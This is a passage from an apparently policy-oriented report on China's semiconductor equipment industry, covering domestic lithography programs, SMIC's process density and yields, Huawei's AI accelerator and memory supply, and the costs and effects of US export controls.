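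CSET's data come from revenue that companies report to TechInsights, which fills the gaps with modeling. The data leave out machines that a group builds only for its own use, so they could miss part of what Huawei and its partners are developing. They also assign companies to countries by ownership. China's share of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover resist, doubled to 35 percent, but the largest supplier, Mattson, is a Chinese-owned company based in the United States.

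A localization rate covers one year's purchases, and a fab that buys a third of its etchers from Chinese makers this year still runs mostly foreign ones. Even the equipment classes with the highest rates in Yole's table are far below the threshold in the Senate's version of the MATCH Act, under which Chinese makers would have to be able to meet 75 percent of demand. Chinese firms come closest in simple test equipment. They have 69 percent of world sales of testers for linear and discrete chips, which do things like regulate power, but only 5 percent of sales of testers for complex processors.

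### The main firms and the state's money

Naura has the widest range of any Chinese toolmaker. It has about 5 percent of world sales in dry etching and 10 percent in physical vapor deposition, and it also makes chemical vapor deposition and stripping tools. AMEC has another 5 percent of dry etching sales and entered chemical vapor deposition in 2024. Piotech specializes in chemical vapor deposition, where it won nearly all of its 4 percent share in two years. ACM Research Shanghai, a subsidiary of a Californian company, is best known for cleaning machines.

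Hwatsing accounts for almost all of China's gain in polishing. Its technology comes from research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000. The university's holding company and the Tianjin city government founded the firm in 2013, and SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT now use its machines. Reaching a tenth of the world market took more than 20 years from the start of that research, even though polishing machines are among the simpler types of chipmaking equipment.

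SiCarrier, based in Shenzhen, is newer and harder to assess. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes it as a Huawei-linked company that hires aggressively from foreign toolmakers and is reportedly developing machines for 28 nm production. Huawei denies any affiliation with it.

The government supports toolmakers mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its second phase invested in several toolmakers, and CSET expects the third phase to invest more than $47 billion across the chip industry, with lithography as a priority. CSIS cites an announcement of $43 billion for EUV alone, which is nearly as much as the whole third phase. The two figures probably overlap, or the $43 billion covers much more than EUV.

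CSIS argues that this way of funding research produces duplicated projects and "rotten tails", ventures that keep their political backing after they have failed technically. The success of Chinese firms in etching and polishing tools suggests that such waste need not prevent progress. But those firms had working fabs as customers, which a scanner maker has much more trouble getting.

### From a part to a production machine

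News about Chinese lithography often runs together five stages of development:

1. a working component, such as a light source on a test bench;
2. a complete machine, in which the source, optics, stages and software run together;
3. a printed pattern, with lines of the intended size on a wafer;
4. a qualified tool, which a fab has tested over many wafers and accepted for production;
5. volume production, in which fabs use the tool to make chips for sale.

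The word "production" adds to the confusion. A company can mass-produce scanners that no fab has yet qualified.

According to CSIS, Chinese firms, universities and local governments have reasons to exaggerate their progress, because good news brings them recognition and money from Beijing. The city government of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine, Xizhi, with a claimed line width of 8 nanometers, and Chinese media presented it as a way around the export controls. The machine may well print lines that narrow, but electron-beam machines are far too slow to mass-produce chips. Rumors that China could make 5 nm chips with its own equipment circulated for years before they proved false.

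### Immersion scanners

On July 27, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell 8 percent. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna in a report that The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

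Aishengna was founded in August 2023. Two state-owned shareholders back it with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. Reuters' source said the company had absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and from Yuliangsheng, a startup that began as part of SiCarrier and was testing a DUV prototype in 2025. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

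Reports differ on the number of machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a September Financial Times report of a target of 12 for Yuliangsheng by the end of the year. The higher number may reflect faster progress or include prototypes that the earlier reports left out.

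SMEE also said at a trade fair in 2026 that its 28 nm immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation. The project is at least four years late. The scanner could be the same machine under another name, since the companies share staff, or it could be a separate design.

SMIC has bought some of Yuliangsheng's scanners and is testing them, but it still relies on ASML's for production. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is testing a 28 nm model and using multiple patterning to make 7 nm-class chips. The scanner seems further from making AI processors in TrendForce's account of the same Financial Times story, which says the current tests use less complex chips and AI chips are the eventual aim. TrendForce's account seems more likely, since Reuters' source said the scanner needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's.

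The machines can evidently print patterns, because SMIC could hardly test them on chips otherwise. Qualification is a much larger step. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Aishengna has disclosed none of these. Overlay is the most important for AI chips, because 7 nm requires repeated exposures that must line up.

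A domestic scanner limited to 28 nm could still help China make AI processors indirectly, because fabs could use it for older chips and move their best ASML scanners to 7 nm lines. But twenty machines in 2027 would be less than a quarter of the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China bought from abroad in 2024. The domestic machines would matter more if ASML had to stop selling and servicing its scanners in China.

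### Huawei's role

Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei is "playing a project management role" in the DUV effort. Lin argued that a prototype achieves nothing alone, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to act together and someone has to organize them. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that China previously lacked a company with enough money and influence to make a fab commit to an unproven domestic tool.

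Huawei runs the new scanner on its own production lines and helps the scanner's makers get machines into SMIC. This could remove one of the main obstacles to any rival of ASML, the lack of a fab willing to try its machine.

Huawei also invests in the weakest parts of the supply chain. Its venture arm, Habo, and a fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. Zhiqi's former parent, Castech, makes crystals for lasers and has named both ASML and Huawei as customers. Habo also backs Beijing RSLaser. RSLaser has supplied lasers for SMEE's older scanners and reportedly for its 28 nm machine, so China seems closer to making its own lasers than its own lenses.

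### The Zeiss lenses

Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to the Financial Times' sources. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Both statements can be true, because used ASML scanners contain Zeiss lenses, and the sources said the lenses could come from China's secondary market.

If that is where the lenses come from, their supply limits how many scanners Yuliangsheng can build. A lens designed for air cannot reach the numerical aperture of an immersion lens, so each lens would have to come from an immersion scanner or a stock of spares. Moving a lens from a working ASML machine to a Chinese one does not increase China's total number of scanners. Reusing a lens makes sense for a prototype, because engineers can test their stages, software and laser with a lens they know to be good, and it would also make sense if the ASML machine had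 broken down but its lens still worked. But a plan to build 20 scanners a year probably requires a Chinese lens or a steady supply of old machines.

TrendForce reports that only some of the prototypes depend on foreign lenses and lasers. The quality of the Chinese lenses may be the most important unknown in the DUV program.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In a December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, Potkin reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen, working in much greater secrecy, had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. Two people familiar with the project said it generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. They did not say whether it had printed test patterns.

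Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's own. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, and some worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. Government recruitment programs paid experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, was recruited to a state institute in Shanghai, where the team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. ASML has had little success in stopping such losses through the courts. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing.

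The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers. According to two sources, it also contains export-controlled components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates, each filmed by an individual camera, disassemble and reassemble components of DUV and EUV machines and earn a bonus when they succeed.

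Optics are the prototype's main weakness. A state institute in Changchun got EUV light through the optical system, which made the machine operational, but the sources said the optics still need significant refinement. The team also failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made its own many times larger to get more power, though size hardly matters to a government that wants chips at any cost.

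In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never delivered an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment designed specifically for one, according to *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück* (trend.at, 2026).

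A complete machine would be hard to divert because ASML's engineers install and maintain each one. American officials may have heard about the Shenzhen prototype and its salvaged parts, but no public evidence settles the question. ASML's denial covers only its own deliveries. A supplier or middleman could have sold EUV parts without its knowledge.

### A 15-watt light source

Langdao Silex, a company that came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai in October 2026. The source uses a laser to make plasma, as ASML's does. The company claims more than 15 watts of EUV and over 100 hours of continuous operation, and exhibition staff said that 90 percent of the parts were Chinese. But Langdao does not state where it measured the power, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*.

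The measured power of an EUV source depends heavily on where it is measured. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists a 1,000-watt laser and a conversion efficiency above 2 percent, which would give a little over 20 watts at the plasma. A collector mirror like ASML's catches only about two-fifths of that, so the 15 watts given for Langdao's source was probably measured near the plasma and not at the scanner's entrance. ASML's 2017 source lost about four-fifths of its usable light on the way to the scanner. With the same losses, Langdao's would deliver about 3 watts.

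The table applies the 2017 timing estimates to both readings of Langdao's figure, assuming mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

| Light source | Power entering the scanner | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2026 | 600 W | 220 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | 125 |
| Langdao, if all 15 watts reach the scanner | 15 W | 12 |
| Langdao, if it measured at the plasma | 3 W | 2 to 3 |

These rates would be far too low for a commercial foundry, but a state program might accept them. Printing the EUV layers of the processors for one gigawatt of data centers takes about 278,000 wafer passes a year. If the scanners ran half the time, this would require five or six of them at 12 wafers an hour, or about 26 at the lower rate. This estimate excludes memory and again assumes excellent mirrors, which China is not known to have.

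Running reliably may be harder than reaching 15 watts. A hundred hours is about four days. By 2017, ASML had collectors that lasted the equivalent of 23 days of nonstop firing at far higher power, which throws off more tin. Langdao calls the model a low-power source on its product page, and such a source could be useful sooner for inspecting masks or testing mirrors and resists. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, compared it to the sources South Korea's Esol makes for inspection systems. Langdao is also developing a more powerful model.

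Langdao has shown a component, but a scanner also needs others, such as a stage that repeatedly checks and corrects the wafer's position. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML's stage does this 20,000 times a second. It isn't publicly known whether the Shenzhen prototype uses Langdao's technology or a different, stronger light source.

### How far each program has got

| Program | Latest stage with public evidence | Still missing |
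|---|---|---|
| SMEE's i-line scanners | Volume production of old kinds of chips | Finer resolution |
| Aishengna and Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV | Printed patterns, in fab trials | Qualification, and perhaps a Chinese lens |
| SMEE's 28 nm scanner | Final customer validation, by its own account | Qualification |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Complete machine | Working chips and better optics |
| Langdao's EUV source | Working component | More power, long-term stability and the rest of the scanner |

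These rows rest on different kinds of evidence. Langdao showed its light source in public and had reason to impress investors and officials. The Shenzhen team tried to keep its prototype secret, so it lacked the usual motive to boast, but the report relies on anonymous sources whose claims outsiders cannot test.

### Forecasts for a usable EUV machine

Predictions range from 2028 to well after 2036, partly because the people making them mean different things by success.

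| Who | What they expect | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 | An official target |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | Working chips by about 2030 | Inside knowledge of the machine's problems |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | Mass production of the light source in 2029 to 2031 | The company's own progress |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive (April 2025) | "Many, many years" to develop the technology | ASML's experience |
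| Experts whom Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, cites | Doubt a viable machine within ten years | Langdao's low power and other technical hurdles |

Patel's forecast of a few working Chinese machines by 2030 is close to what the project's insiders expect. All About Industries relayed an earlier rumor that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. But by December 2025, the only known prototype had not made a chip.

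The Korean experts emphasize earlier announcements that led nowhere. Ahn recalled that China "created a buzz" a few years ago with a DUV machine but had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Ahn thinks China may be publicizing prototypes to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These are good reasons to discount Langdao's timetable, but they explain little about a prototype the government tried to hide.

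ASML's history gives a rough check on China's timeline. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV went on sale 18 years later, in 2019. At that pace, China would sell its first EUV-made chips in 2043, 18 years after the Shenzhen prototype. A fairer starting point may be ASML's 2010 preproduction machine, which, like the Shenzhen prototype, had a complete optical system and a very weak source. Commercial chips followed nine years after that machine, which would mean 2034 for China.

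China could be faster because commercial EUV already exists, so "they aren't starting from zero", as Potkin's report puts it. Its engineers know which design works, some of them helped develop it, and its fabs would accept a machine that TSMC would reject. It could also be slower, because ASML had Zeiss, Cymer and Trumpf, while China has to build up an equivalent for each, and even the project's own people are worried about the optics.

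It therefore seems plausible that China will make a few working chips with its own EUV machines around 2030 but have no commercially viable scanner before 2036. Between those dates, it might run a small number of slow, unreliable machines at a loss. Whether they would be worth having depends less on the light source than on how soon Chinese mirrors are good enough for the machines to print full-size processors with an acceptable yield.

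## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

In late 2025 Huawei began selling the Mate 80, a phone whose main processor comes from SMIC. SMIC has no EUV machines, yet the chip fits slightly more transistors into a square millimeter than chips made with TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses EUV. The controls have not kept China from making fairly advanced chips. They have had a clearer effect on how many AI processors China can make and how well they perform.

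### What SMIC makes without EUV

Teardowns are better evidence about SMIC than company announcements, because anyone can buy a phone and examine its processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that the Mate 80's processor, the Kirin 9030, is made with a process called N+3. This process is a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology but is still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

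Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared slices of the Kirin 9030 with those of a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process. They calculated density from the area of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element. The table gives their measurements and projections for SMIC's next two processes. The figure for N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin processors, comes from Epoch AI (2026), a research group that has modeled Huawei's chip production.

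| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Uses EUV | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Yes | Several generations old |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No | On sale in phones |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | No | Projection, about equal to TSMC's 5 nm |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | No | Projection, with power wiring on the back of the chip |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes | Current |

SMIC's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake. The tighter spacing doesn't put SMIC ahead, because Intel carries power on the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. SMIC also needs quadruple patterning to achieve its spacing, while double patterning is enough for TSMC's N6. Under Ahmad and Wagner's projection, SMIC's N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer.

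Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the leading Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing process.

### Capacity and yield

A teardown proves that SMIC can make a working chip, but it doesn't show how many defective chips SMIC had to discard. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They work at SemiAnalysis, which has investigated Huawei's network of fabs, and call these figures conservative. Capacity outside SMIC will probably grow too, because Huawei is building its own fabs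 and, according to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

Patel and colleagues describe SMIC's yields as poor but give no percentage. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimeters each. The yield formula then gives the number of fatal defects:

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per square centimeter

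That is more than twice the 0.10 in the earlier example of a process with EUV. The next table applies it to the processor dies in Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, which have two of these dies each.

| Die | Area | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 |

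Huawei would get more than twice as much working silicon from each wafer by switching to smaller dies. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the switch.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months on similar TSMC nodes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

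Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's capacity limits China's production of AI chips. At 50 good dies per wafer, a million Ascend 950s would take about 3,300 wafers a month, or 6 percent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. The estimate and their claim could both be right if SMIC uses most of its advanced lines for phone processors. Yield on large dies could also be much lower than the formula predicts. At 7 good dies per wafer, the same million accelerators would take about 24,000 wafers a month, which would make SMIC a serious bottleneck.

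### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The second figure in the table comes from an earlier Epoch AI report, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | Testimony to Congress |
| Epoch AI, earlier report | 400,000 | Huawei's reported target |
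| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Supplies of dies and memory |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Its own estimate |

The two highest figures are probably closest to the truth, because they account for the parts that Huawei got from abroad. They are not fully independent, since Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data.

Because of those foreign parts, the number of accelerators shipped is a poor guide to what SMIC can do. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for a proxy company that passed them to Huawei, in breach of US export controls. The Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain roughly 2 million dies. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all of them, even if a fifth were lost in packaging, though SMIC made some of the dies too.

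For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported as Huawei's own expectation. It built the estimate up from each source of memory:

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
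| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch AI's later estimate. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei designed the 950PR to use it. That chip mainly handles the stage in which a model processes its input, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer.

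### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone sold 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and China will then depend on smuggling and on its own memory makers, above all CXMT.

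CXMT plans limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory used in many recent accelerators, by the end of 2026. Two people told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of its chips are usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. At a yield of 25 percent, 30,000 wafers give as much usable memory as about 11,000 at SK Hynix's yield. Even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM from a source it did not name.

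The lack of EUV is probably not CXMT's main problem, since Micron made its HBM3E without it. Stacking the dies and connecting them with vertical wires is difficult in itself, and the United States has restricted some of the tools for it. But CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and in 2025 it could still buy advanced Japanese tools for making the vertical wires. The tool controls alone therefore can't explain its low yield.

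### Chinese output next to Nvidia's and TSMC's

Epoch AI compares accelerators by dividing their peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that shipped in 2022. By that measure, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators for 2026 equal about 23 million. Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of the ranges most favorable to Huawei. McGuire reached the same 4 percent in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, and expects the share to fall to 2 percent in 2027.

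Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. If Huawei produces 80 percent of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the whole country makes the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's share is only 60 percent, China's total is about 6 percent of Nvidia's. China's total is an even smaller share of the AI computing power TSMC produces, because TSMC also manufactures AI processors for Google, AMD and others.

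Peak speed is an imperfect measure. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would ship 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2028 but only about 1 percent of Nvidia's total arithmetic speed.

Comparing wafer counts would hide most of the gap. At two dies per accelerator and 48 usable dies per wafer, as assumed earlier, Nvidia's accelerators need about 20,000 processor wafers a month, or about 80,000 at Patel's higher ratio, which includes the other chips in a data center. SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month fall within that range, but each wafer yields fewer good dies, those dies have half the transistor density, and Huawei lacks the memory to go with them.

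### What China would have built with EUV

Without any controls, Huawei would probably still buy its processors from TSMC. Until 2020, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first two for 5 nm. It is more useful to ask what SMIC would have done with EUV machines, including the one it reportedly ordered in 2018.

Other chipmakers' progress gives a rough estimate of how much the lack of EUV has delayed SMIC. TSMC went from 7 nm to 5 nm in two years. Intel, which could buy EUV machines throughout, took about four years over a comparable step. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, and Epoch AI thinks SMIC's 5 nm-class N+4 process will probably appear in a Huawei accelerator in late 2028. That step would have taken six years, so the lack of EUV may have delayed SMIC by two to four years. Some of the delay has other causes, such as the loss of service from American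 toolmakers, but with EUV, SMIC might also have moved on to 3 nm by then.

More advanced processors would not have helped much in 2026 without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year, using dies made without EUV. Each 910C equals about 0.79 of an H100 by Epoch AI's measure. The last row of the table also assumes that the process is as dense as N3P and that doubling the density doubles the speed of each chip.

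| Scenario for 2026 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| All the memory Huawei is likely to get | 0.88 | 4% |
| Present process, enough HBM | 4 | 17% |
| N3P-class process, enough HBM | 8 | 34% |

The last row overstates the benefit of the scanners, because it assumes that SMIC would have matched TSMC's current process just by owning the same ones. Even on that assumption, the better process would only double Huawei's output, while enough memory would more than quadruple it.

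EUV will become more important relative to memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as CXMT expands. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, partly because Nvidia's processors are made on better nodes.

Huawei's response is to stack two processor dies, a design it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54 percent gain in density for its 2026 phone chip. Stacking is much harder for an AI processor, because both dies have to work and large dies are more likely to have defects. If 70 percent of small dies work, about half of the stacked pairs will, but if only 12 percent of very large dies work, just over 1 percent of the pairs will. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked version of its Ascend AI processor before 2030, two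 years after Nvidia's first stacked processors are due.

### Separating the tool controls from everything else

Tool controls are only one of several influences on China's supply of computing power, and each leaves different evidence.

| Influence | Where its effect is visible |
|---|---|
| Controls on EUV and other tools | Density, cost and yield of SMIC's chips |
| Ban on foundries making Huawei's chips | Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC |
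| Controls on HBM | Processor dies waiting for memory |
| Controls on finished accelerators | China's purchases from Nvidia, and demand for Huawei's chips |
| Smuggling and proxy companies | Foreign parts inside Ascends |
| Chinese subsidies | New fabs and domestic tools |

The transistor density of SMIC's chips is the best measure of the tool controls' effect, because neither HBM nor imported processors affect it. Total computing power is the worst measure, because it includes computing that restrictions on scanners don't affect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14 percent of the world's stock, a much larger share than China makes, because it includes imported and smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

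A single decision about chips can outweigh years of controls on chipmaking tools. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei's proxy were equivalent to about a million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), more than Huawei's expected output in 2026. CFR calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s from the United States to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

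Chip controls also help the companies that the tool controls are meant to hold back. Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI computing market before the controls. Now Chinese buyers must buy mostly from Huawei and its domestic competitors, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, China would have more computing power but might well make fewer accelerators of its own.

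### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026) relayed the remark from Reuters in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Dassen has sales to protect, but his reasoning is plausible, because a fab that cannot buy foreign machines has a strong reason to help a Chinese toolmaker improve.

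Supporters of controls reply that China had already decided to replace foreign tools. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, seven years before the first big round of American controls. CSET says that China stepped up its efforts after the plan and that the controls accelerated them further. How much the controls accelerated them remains in dispute.

Huawei is the best evidence for ASML's side. While TSMC made its chips, Huawei had little reason to finance a Chinese scanner. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency across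 the chip supply chain by 2028. Huawei would be very unlikely to do this if it could still order from TSMC.

Chinese toolmakers gained the most market share in simple machines such as chip testers, where their share rose by 24 percentage points, and the least in atomic layer deposition and lithography. This suggests that the controls were not the main cause of substitution. If they were, Chinese toolmakers should have gained most where the controls were tightest. The controls may still have had some effect, because chipmakers that fear further controls may switch to Chinese tools before they have to.

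Chinese firms' share of the polishing market jumped in 2023, just after the first big American controls. The timing suggests that the controls contributed, but Chinese fabs were also buying far more equipment of every kind. If China's share of all purchases grew as much as its share of the five largest toolmakers' revenue, Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales would have risen by more than half even if no fab had changed its preferences. Chinese toolmakers' share in polishing rose sevenfold, so extra demand can't explain all of the increase.

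Purchasing records from individual fabs would be much better evidence. Researchers could compare how quickly fabs on the Entity List and similar fabs that could still buy abroad switched to Chinese machines of the same type. A faster switch at the listed fabs would support ASML's claim. If both groups switched at the same pace, subsidies and government pressure would be the better explanation, although unlisted fabs might also have switched quickly because they feared being listed next.

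Chinese industry observers cited in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) call domestic substitution irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, looser rules would only delay ASML's loss of much of its Chinese market.

Even if the controls speed up substitution, they can still hold China back for years. Suppose a sales ban from 2027 brought a competitive Chinese immersion scanner forward from 2032 to 2030. Chinese fabs would have fewer good scanners for three years and would benefit from the earlier domestic machine only after that. The delay probably outweighs the acceleration in lithography, because the state and Huawei are already putting enormous effort into scanners. ASML's argument is stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are much closer to what fabs need.

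### What the toolmakers lose

Toolmakers' sales in China grew as the controls tightened, so their loss is mostly additional sales they might have made, which nobody can measure directly. The House committee's figures imply one part of that loss, a fall of about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024 in the three American firms' annual sales to companies already under restrictions. Several Japanese toolmakers still got well over 40 percent of their revenue from China in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so they have more to lose from a new round of controls.

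Lost sales could eventually lead to less research. Morningstar, cited by ABC News, considers €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk from the MATCH Act. If ASML lost all of those sales and cut research in proportion, its research budget would shrink by €0.7 billion to €1 billion a year.

That outcome is unlikely while machines are scarce and ASML can find other buyers. ASML expects its total sales to grow by about €12 billion in 2026. Toolmakers that depend on older kinds of chips have fewer alternative customers. A slump in AI spending would hurt all toolmakers.

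Some of the money that foreign suppliers lose goes to their Chinese competitors. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and that its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier. SMIC can invest those profits in more capacity. But Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, points out that such results come mainly from Chinese customers buying older kinds of chips. China's chip exports also doubled in value in the first eight months of 2026, to $257 billion, but mostly because the average price nearly doubled, while the number of chips rose by only about 4 percent.

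### Chinese retaliation

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of materials that other countries' industries need. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its first controls on immersion scanners, China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. On December 3, 2024, one day after the United States issued its largest set of tool controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

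China's controls on rare earths have done more to change American policy. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them, so not all the damage can be attributed to chip controls. In October 2025, ten days after the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced much wider rules. They would have covered foreign products with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review for use in advanced chips.

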